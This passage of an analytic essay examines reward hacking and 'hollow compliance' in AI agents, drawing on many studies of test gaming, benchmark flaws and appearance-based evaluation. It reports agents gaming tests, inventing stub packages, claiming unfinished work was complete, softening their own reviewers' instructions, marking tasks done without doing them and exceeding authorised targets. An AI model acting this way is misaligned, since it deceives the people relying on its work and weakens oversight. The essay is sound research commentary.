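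The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums differ in more than scale, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other. The same holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible or are nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain open sets.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needed, which is that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. It also derives the main theorem from a more general one that covers errors in an agent's model of the world as well as in its reward.

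In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. Yet it gives the same reward to a robot that cleans all three rooms and one that skips the kitchen. Even an unhackable check can therefore be incomplete and may accept hollow work.

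If the true reward is 1 for an output that performs the function and 0 otherwise, then under this definition a pass-or-fail check on single outputs is hackable exactly when both hollow compliance and wrongful rejection are possible. The toy model has no wrongful rejections, so its check is unhackable when we compare single outputs. But an agent produces a mixture of outputs, and the check is hackable when we compare the mixtures at steps 50 and 100. The pass rate rises from 96% to almost 100%, while the genuine share falls from 57% to 35%.

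Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", since it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only misranked policies are ones that training would never find. They also write that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the toy model, reward minus effort, meets this definition too. At the start, it has a correlation of about 0.81 with performing the function, but the policy that maximises it produces only hollow outputs.

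### Isomorphic mimicry

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a similar problem in government institutions. It adapts the term isomorphic mimicry from the sociology of organisations to describe how an organisation keeps its legitimacy by imitating the forms of successful institutions without performing their function. The paper argues that an organisation can earn legitimacy by what it achieves or by resembling organisations that succeed elsewhere. Development agencies encourage resemblance because they find it easier to report on training sessions and reforms than on whether anything works better.

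One of their cases is the Solomon Islands, which was recovering from violence in the early 2000s. An international mission to restore security and justice built a modern courthouse and jail, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. Magistrates visited infrequently, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. This is good evidence that an institution can have the form without the function, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the mission might have built the courthouse sincerely believing that magistrates would follow.

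The first three steps of the mechanism carry over well. Donors accept buildings as progress, a building can stand empty, and putting one up is easier than running a court system. The fourth step differs because the ministry and the donor may both have reasons to leave the arrangement alone. A ministry that imitates successful ones keeps its funding and standing, and the donor gets something to show at the end of the year. The company, however, gains nothing from hollow payments tests unless it only wants to impress an auditor.

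Pritchett and colleagues also describe mimicry as camouflage, which suggests that there is something to hide. But a language model learns to write tests from examples that people wrote, so even its good tests will resemble those examples, and the resemblance is no sign of concealment. The company can also put a deliberate mistake in the refund code and see this afternoon whether any test fails, whereas a donor may need years to find out whether a court system works.

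## What coding agents deliver when tests define success

A test that runs a program is harder to fool than a page count, because the program has to behave correctly to pass. But the test only checks the code it runs, and the requester may have wanted different code. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which agents passed nearly every test but often left out or did not use parts of what the task asked for.

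### One table, 222 tests, 18 runs

The task was to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, the component library behind Office and Teams. The original is about 5,800 lines of code and runs on React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to rewrite it for Angular, another framework, as a library other developers could use in their applications. The instructions called for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos". Where the instructions were ambiguous, the original code was the standard for correctness, including its bugs.

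222 tests defined success, and the original passes all of them. Each test operates a web browser, for example by clicking column headers or pressing arrow keys, and checks for the original's behaviour. The tests ran against a demo, a small application that displays the table, because a library does nothing visible until an application uses it. Agents that could run the tests saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

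The researchers compared three sets of instructions:

- No tests: the agent checks its own work and stops when it believes the library is complete and correct.
- Tests with a warning: the agent can run the tests, but "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- Tests without the warning: the agent verifies its work with the tests, and stops when they pass and it has covered what the task requires.

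The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, three times under each set of instructions. They also checked whether the demo really used four parts of the library, which handle row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Instructions | Model | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Parts of the library unused or missing, out of 4 |
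|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. They wrote small tests of their own, but these didn't cover behaviour that appears only when someone uses the table. One agent considered trying its work in a browser but decided its own tests were enough, although it had missed 33 behaviours.

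When agents had the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The exception was a GPT-5.5 run in which the agent never used the tests. It finished in about nine minutes and delivered a library much like those from the runs without tests.

### What the score depended on

In seven of the twelve runs with tests available, five by GPT-5.5 and two by Opus 4.7, at least one part of the library was unused or missing. A part was unused if the demo ran its own copy instead of calling the library's, and missing if only the demo had a working version. One of GPT-5.5's six runs put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library.

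The researchers confirmed these findings by ablation, which means disabling a component to see what depends on it. Two runs, one from each model, had passed all 29 tests of column resizing. When they replaced the resizing code in GPT-5.5's library with code that does nothing, all 29 tests still passed. The same change to Opus 4.7's library made 12 of them fail. Across the experiment, disabling any of the 12 unused parts changed no test results.

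The payments tests could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company checks the agent's work by putting a mistake into the refund code and running a script that the agent supplied. The script might compare the balances itself and report the mistake, even though the test file that the engineers will use compares nothing. The company would then have checked the function of the script instead of the test file. Hidden tests of the same script might not help either. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, measures gaming by the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. That gap could be close to zero for the Angular demos, because they behave like the original.

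However, the ablation does not show that the unused parts are broken. Another developer might import the unused sorting code and find that it works. Ma and colleagues wrote small applications to test the libraries from the runs without tests, and could have tried the unused parts the same way. For the 12 unused parts, the high score gives no evidence about the library. The clearest cases of hollow compliance are therefore the eight parts missing across three runs.

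The zeros in the first two rows also depend partly on how the study defines the problem. The runs without tests were scored through applications that the researchers wrote, so no demo by the agent could bypass the library. One of the libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, but the audit doesn't count this as a fault.

Access to the tests also helped. In all three runs with the warning, Opus 4.7 produced a library that the demo used and that passed every test, which is much closer to the request than a library missing at least 33 behaviours. Its runs with tests took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them. But it left out other things that a library's users might want. All three runs without tests included the file needed to publish the library and at least ten files of the model's own tests, while none of the six runs with tests included either.

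The warning may have helped Opus 4.7, since both of its affected runs lacked it. But with only six runs, both would fall in the group without the warning one time in five by chance, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in both runs where it received the warning and used the tests.

### Integrity or competence

Developers normally test a component library through a demo that uses it. Ma and colleagues consider two explanations for why an agent would copy the library's behaviour into the demo instead. The agent may know what the demo is for and copy the behaviour anyway, which is a failure of integrity, or it may not realise what the demo is for, which is a failure of competence.

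Some of what the agents wrote supports the first explanation. GPT-5.5 wrote in one run that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library was missing three of the four parts. Ma and colleagues see support for the second in the final messages, where agents describe complete libraries that they haven't delivered, apparently without noticing the difference. But a dishonest agent would write much the same message. One of their examples is also weaker than they suggest, because the run that claimed to have added "selection/sort/sizing services" had added them, although its demo never used them.

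A lack of skill seems unlikely, because GPT-5.5 built real libraries when it had no tests. It may have lost track of the goal of building a library while working through a list of failing tests, which would be a failure of competence but not of programming ability. The records don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers saw only summaries of the models' reasoning. Early in the paper they say the agent "is not cheating", but later they lean towards the integrity explanation.

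They also report that no agent in the 18 runs chose, without prompting, to test its work as a user would. Results on other tasks are more mixed. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its demo program in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. But running a script takes one command, which is much less work than trying out a table in a browser.

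Ma and colleagues argue that a well-controlled single case can show that something happens and how it happens. They leave open how often it happens, which a single case can't show. They studied one task and one agent program, with models that were no longer the newest by late 2026.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Studies with larger samples have looked at patches, which are sets of changes to existing code. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three tools had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the patches broke something that the developers' own fix did not.

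They then had a language model write new tests designed to pass with one of the two fixes and fail with the other. These tests revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the remaining 51. Assuming the sample is typical, they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

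One of the wrong patches was for a bug in a mathematics library. When the user had switched off automatic evaluation, the library could fail to create a point and wrongly report that its coordinates were imaginary. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but the library would then also accept coordinates that really were imaginary. No test in the benchmark tried imaginary coordinates with evaluation off.

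The 51 undecided patches make it hard to give a single error rate. The researchers had the bug report, the developers' fix and a test that exposed the difference, and still couldn't say which behaviour was right. Better tests wouldn't necessarily resolve such cases, because somebody would first have to decide what the software ought to do. In 27% of the sample, the difference came from something extra in the agent's patch, compared with 5% where it came from something missing.

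METR's March 2026 study relied on project maintainers, who could make such decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing which patches came from an AI. To adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, the share of 47 original human fixes that the maintainers accepted. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated scores.

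The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the automated tests to passing them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the code quality. Fussiness about style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because METR got similar results when it counted as acceptable any patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way there.

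METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally see. METR found some signs that the gap was widening by about 10 points a year, but the evidence was much weaker when METR included only the best model at each date.

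A maintainer's acceptance of a change is also an imperfect test of success. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 changes by coding agents after open-source projects had merged them, and compared them with 5,044 human changes to the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent. The comparison doesn't show that agents are worse at the same work, because people may give them different kinds of work.

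### Working code that fails the tests

Tests that are too strict cause the opposite error by rejecting correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later that year, it audited the new benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

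Tests for some of the broken tasks required unstated details, while tests for others checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers considered weak tests the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Even 9.4% may be too low, because the closer review covered only the flagged tasks and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If the broken 30% had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%, so the best models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests account for some of these passes, and memory may account for others. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they knew details that the tests required but the instructions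 left out. An agent that remembers the original solution can therefore pass an over-strict test that rejects another agent's working solution.

Over-strict tests are common in these benchmarks because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often just after naming its functions, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole benchmark, which estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. Some of them required the exact class names that the original developers had used.

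A test can fairly require a particular name when other code depends on it. If other programs at the payments company call a function named `refund`, renaming it would break them. But no other program depends on the name of a new helper function that the agent writes for its own use. An agent can also infer some unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and OpenAI's reviewers tried to separate these from details that no one could reasonably have inferred.

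*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 looked for faults in each task's instructions, working environment and success check, and flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. Wang and colleagues give the example of an over-strict check that fails a program for leaving out an invisible line break at the end, even though it prints the right text.

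The auditing model also makes mistakes. People who reviewed 56 of the major faults it reported fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. It clearly identified only 14 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently fixed. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, as one would expect if wrongful rejections were common. But the audit defines a major fault as one that makes a task unsolvable, so it is better suited to finding wrongful rejections than hollow passes.

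Such audits are at least cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes a similar tool, reports that checking 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. In another scientific benchmark, the tool found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed.

Estimates of how often tests wrongly reject work vary widely. METR's maintainers also reviewed patches for 27 problems where the automated tests had rejected the agent's work, and found a valid patch for only one. OpenAI's figure for the same benchmark was much higher, about a third, but it came from problems that its model did not consistently solve.

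### Newer models

Most of the detailed evidence concerns models from before the second half of 2026. The newer results come from different tasks and don't repeat the earlier experiments. Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) scores patches by criteria based on what open-source maintainers would accept. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch can earn partial marks but gets zero if it fails an essential criterion, so these scores aren't the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

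The same two models led another benchmark, SWE-CoWork, which places each agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, whose requirements are scattered and sometimes conflict. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the two models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

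Much of the difference between 63% and 8% could come from requiring an agent to pass every test in an assignment, rather than from hollow compliance, where an agent passes the tests without doing the job. If an assignment has six tests and an agent has an independent 63% chance of passing each one, it would pass all six only about 6% of the time, even if every test were perfect. Most of these assignments may therefore have openly failed at least one test.

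*AgentSWE* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It has coding agents build or improve other AI agents, then tests the results on cases the builders haven't seen. The builders often fitted their work to the visible cases. They also delivered programs that looked complete to a reader but didn't work, and claimed to have finished things that their own records showed they hadn't.

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied agents that prepare a computer to run a piece of software. Matter built small projects that needed a package the agents couldn't legitimately obtain, such as one on a private server that required a password. The projects' tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement for the package or changed the tests. The correct response was to report that the setup was impossible.

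In the first trials, the agents usually wrote a stub, a stand-in with the right name but none of the real functions, and the supervising software usually recorded a success. Programmers use stubs to test code that depends on an outside service, and at this stage no rule forbade the agents from writing them. An engineer who knew about the stub might not mind, but one who saw only that the tests had passed would wrongly believe that the project was ready to use.

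Matter then told one agent, running on the model Qwen3.5 Plus, not to replace missing packages and to report the problem instead. The agent still replaced them in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. Putting the rule in the project's documentation helped even less. Agents invented the package in 21 of 24 runs, partly because many never opened the file.

The most effective remedy combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. With this remedy, neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor the newer GPT-5.6 Luna invented the package in any of 16 runs in a simpler agent that Matter built. The sample is small, and the remedy didn't transfer easily to the two existing agents. Both also needed a dedicated command for reporting that they were stuck, and for one of them Matter also had to replace the instructions with a version that put less emphasis on passing the tests.

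## Reports, research and office work judged by appearance

A company can check whether its payments tests catch mistakes by putting one into the refund code and running them. It can't test a report this way, because a report does its job when somebody reads it and makes a decision, perhaps weeks after the agent delivered it. Even then, a bad decision may have causes unrelated to the report.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly answered that on either date she would have lived there long enough to qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. Even if everything in such advice is true, Anna could unknowingly delay the sale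 past the deadline. She would also have trouble noticing the omission, since she asked for advice because she didn't know the rules.

Most checks on a document don't cover the decision its reader will make with it. A rubric lists what the document should contain, a language model scores it, or a busy recipient skims it. Suppose the agent that wrote the fifty hollow payments tests also writes a note for the manager who decides when to release software. The agent reports that all fifty tests pass, that they run the code for charges and refunds, and that coverage is 90%. The note is accurate and would satisfy a rubric that required those facts, but the manager could still approve a release without knowing that nothing checks the balance after a refund.

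### Apparent-success-seeking

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a pattern he calls apparent-success-seeking, in which a model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. His account is based on his own experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and is not a controlled study. Greenblatt often gives models very hard tasks and leaves them to work unsupervised for long periods. He expects the problems to be much rarer when someone works closely with a model on ordinary programming.

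He found that Opus 4.5 regularly stopped before finishing large, loosely specified tasks and reported that it had finished. Its reports often contained a long list of everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and played down or omitted what it hadn't done. The unfinished parts were usually the harder ones, where a reader couldn't easily see whether the work was complete.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for slow operations. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because they also ran the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

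In another case, he asked for a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, and the first version gave away an intermediate step in the question itself. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a well-formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but it immediately pointed out the flaw when he asked whether there were any issues.

Greenblatt thinks such answers imply that a model might know "at some level" that its work is deficient. The answers are suggestive, but asking about problems also gives the model a new task of looking for them. He mentions that a model once kept asking him where the problem was after he requested a review of something that had none. Whether the model knew makes little difference to the person receiving the dataset, because unless she thinks to ask, she still gets a useless dataset with a tidy sample.

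He suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. If a grader can't tell whether a difficult step is missing, a model may score better by quietly skipping it than by trying it and visibly failing. Length penalties could also reward stopping early. This would be the same selection process that produces hollow compliance, but with a grader's impression as the success check instead of a coverage figure.

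Greenblatt infers this cause from the models' behaviour and admits that he is making "a bunch of guesses". Some of the failures may be due to limited ability. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, which he attributes mostly to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. He also saw much more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had started giving models harder tasks at about the same time, so he can't say which model is more prone to cheating.

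Greenblatt found that having another AI review the work helps, but that reviewers are surprisingly easy to fool. The first model's account of its work sometimes persuaded them that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had taken place. A model that launched its own reviewer sometimes gave it instructions that produced a milder review. Runs in which the model cheated also tended to accomplish less but look better, so a reviewer's opinion of a project could be a poor guide to its progress.

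The note about the payments tests could mislead a reviewer in the same way. A reviewer that reads "90% coverage" before opening the test file already has a reason to believe that the tests cover refunds properly. It would do better to read the tests first, or not to see the note at all. Greenblatt told reviewers to distrust existing write-ups, which worked reasonably well on simple cases. On the hardest cases, prompts and reviews he tailored to the problem solved roughly 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

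He gave a probability of about 70% that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for 2027 models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

The evidence on later models is mixed. In a reply to the Redwood Research post, someone from AI Village, a project that sets agents to work on shared goals, reported that its agents had cheated at a hacking challenge by marking the tasks as completed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released later in 2026, describes that model as the company's most aligned and much better at understanding what users intend. When facing a difficult or impossible task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the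 time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, though a model that stays within its permissions can still oversell its work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly but that might not be what the user wanted. This is another personal assessment, but it suggests that the problem Greenblatt described is not limited to one company or to the models of early 2026.

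### How evaluations of professional work decide success

Personal experience can't show how often agents deliver usable work, so researchers test them on tasks like those people do at work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 requests that require current information from the web, such as planning a trip or choosing a product. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles.

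| Evaluation | How it decides success | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts compare the output with a professional's, without knowing which is which | Expert preference |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators judge whether the output is at least as good as a professional's, by a paying client's standards | Human judgment of whether a client would accept it |
| EverydayBench | A language model scores the output against criteria that people wrote for the task, using the results of automatic checks | Conformity to criteria |
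| Epoch AI's work tasks | The output has to meet the rubric that Epoch would apply to an employee | Conformity to an employer's criteria |

None of these procedures measures what happens when someone uses the deliverable. An expert comparing two sales forecasts has a trained sense of what makes a forecast useful, but doesn't have to order stock based on the one they prefer.

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported GDPval's first results, from 220 tasks. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time. In later results, the best model reached roughly 74%. OpenAI has since switched to a second, internal version of the test, which Mowshowitz lists among the benchmarks in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra.

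Appearance may have affected the early results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was only 14% for plain text, compared with 46% for PDFs, 45% for spreadsheets and 48% for slides. The article says the format probably influenced the reviewers. But the plain-text tasks were also different from the others, and the human experts may have been better at them. Reviewers would have to judge the same content as plain text and as a formatted file to separate the two explanations.

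On the Remote Labor Index, models succeed much less often. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The projects include 3D models and animations, which are harder for agents than many office documents, so we can't tell from the gap between this figure and GDPval's which kind of judge is stricter.

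One of the projects asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image, but made it with an image generator instead of from the 3D model as it was supposed to, and the model itself was crude and misshapen. A client who wanted to know how this bathroom would look would learn nothing from the image, though it might satisfy one who only wanted to see a pleasant bathroom.

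EverydayBench tries to include the purpose of a request in its criteria. At least three people write the criteria for each task, and they add needs the user would reasonably expect the agent to consider without being told. In one task, a user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to holidaymakers asks for a quick check of the market. If local rules forbid short-term rentals of whole homes, the plan fails however good the market is. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but didn't look up the rules.

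In other cases, an agent found what the user needed and then left it out. One user wanted official wage figures for software developers, as a stand-in for machine learning engineers. GPT-6.1 Sol found that the official category also includes software testers, but did not mention this in its table or summary. Among four of the strongest configurations, omissions like this accounted for just over half the points lost over unstated needs. The most common research fault was a claim that went further than the web page it cited, usually by adding a plausible detail. For example, an agent advising a bookshop suggested rewarding customers for referrals with anything from a public mention to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the public mention.

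Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate, 54.55%, and all 23 configurations together passed 32.30% of the time. To pass, an output needs a weighted average of at least 85% and no score below 3 out of 5 on any component. If everything else is perfect, it can pass with a 3, which means partial fulfilment, on a component that carries 30% of the weight. Averaging suits faults that each make a document slightly worse, but not a market report whose one serious fault is failing to mention that the business might be illegal, unless the people who write the criteria foresee the problem and give it enough weight.

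A document's value can also change after delivery. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same outputs against the live web, the average score fell from 69% to 63% after 20 days and to 61% after 30. Prices and availability had changed, so a recommendation that was sound when the agent wrote it could be wrong by the time the user acted on it.

Epoch AI's test comes closest to an employer's decision about whether to use the work. In October 2026, the leading models met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that if a human had submitted the work, it would have been "rejected or revised" on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The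 experiment had data and a conclusion, as a good one would, but the conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Newer models didn't change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees. The test covered a small set of tasks from one unusual employer, and many of the outputs may have been useful drafts. Epoch does use AI where the work is good enough. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. The decision to automate is better evidence that the charts work than any score, because Epoch has to use them.

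### What model judges miss

Human experts are expensive, so developers would like language models to do the judging. Huang and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdict depends on what it checks. They had different versions of their evaluator each score the same 50 records of agents' work five times. A model that had only the task's rubric gave an average score of 0.67 out of 1. The full evaluator also received the results of automatic tests and of comparisons with the cited web pages, and it used this evidence to score each component. Its average was 0.50, a quarter lower.

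A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, so the researchers also planted faults in agents' work, such as a swapped price or a slightly changed name. These make a recommendation wrong without making it look any different. The full evaluator caught about 91% of the planted faults. The versions that didn't check the cited pages caught fewer of the subtle ones.

The full evaluator also agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.63 versus 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the annotators used the same rubric and findings as the evaluator, so this agreement shows that the model applies the rubric much as a person would. It doesn't show whether a traveller could follow the itinerary.

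The Center for AI Safety compared a model judge with human verdicts that didn't depend on a shared rubric. The judge opened each deliverable in real applications and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used the judge on two newer models.

| | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the model judge | Minimum share of the judge's acceptances that humans rejected |
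|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column follows from the other two, provided that both rates cover the same projects. Of every 17.9 projects the judge accepted from GPT-5.5, the humans had rejected at least 11.65. The true number is higher if the judge also rejected some work that the humans accepted. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a developer could use it to find out which model was better, but it greatly overstated how much of the work was acceptable.

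The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's lack of skill with professional software. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its geometry to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom image was fake, and a model that can't do this reliably will tend to base its verdict on the image.

The way the agents worked may have added to the error. In the newer setup, a separate AI critic reviewed each deliverable, and the agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. This improved the work, but it also meant that the agents had already adjusted their deliverables to please one AI reviewer before another judged them. Greenblatt noticed a similar effect in his own projects: reviewers' judgment seemed somewhat worse if the agents had been using regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. A simpler explanation is that the threshold may have been too lenient for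 better models from the start, because the researchers set it using models that almost always failed and so had few examples of acceptable work.

### Workslop

Weak documents often go to colleagues, who have to work out what is missing. A popular word for such documents is "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help anyone do the task.

In hollow compliance, the sender saves time by delivering something with the form of a report, and the recipient spends time checking it, asking what it means or redoing the work. Greenblatt describes losing time this way in the Redwood Research post. He had a model merge several approaches to a problem and refine the result. One of the approaches was plainly cheating, but the model's summary hadn't made that clear. An evaluation that scores only the document would miss the recipient's lost time.

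Asking employees how often they receive workslop would give weak evidence of how common it is. They would have to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and they may suspect it more often when a document is bad, which would leave out good AI-assisted work. They would also be estimating lost time from memory. A survey would need a comparison with documents written without AI, because offices had plenty of long, empty reports before 2022. Without that comparison, nobody could tell how many such reports AI has added and how many it has replaced.

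## From a purpose to a specification that can be checked

An agent will advise Anna long before she sells her condo, and will write the payments company's tests long before customers ask for refunds. The agent can only hand over a document or a file, and a success check usually examines only that. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system has to achieve, provides a way to connect the deliverable to the outcome.

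### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, call whatever the developers are going to build the machine, and the part of the world it is meant to affect the environment. They distinguish three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, describes what the customer wants to be true in the environment.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine does at its boundary with the environment.
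- The environment assumptions, K, describe how the environment behaves regardless of what the machine does.

A specification is adequate if

S, K ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from S and K together. The letter K comes from a later paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), in which, as Zave puts it, the environment is "the only thing" that matters when it comes to requirements.

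*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes the 1997 paper's conditions for completing requirements engineering. The developers have to prove R from S and K, and confirm that R expresses everything the customer wants, that K is true, and that S and K are consistent. Without consistency the proof is worthless, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The proof can be rigorous, but the developers can confirm R and K only informally, by asking the customer and looking at the world.

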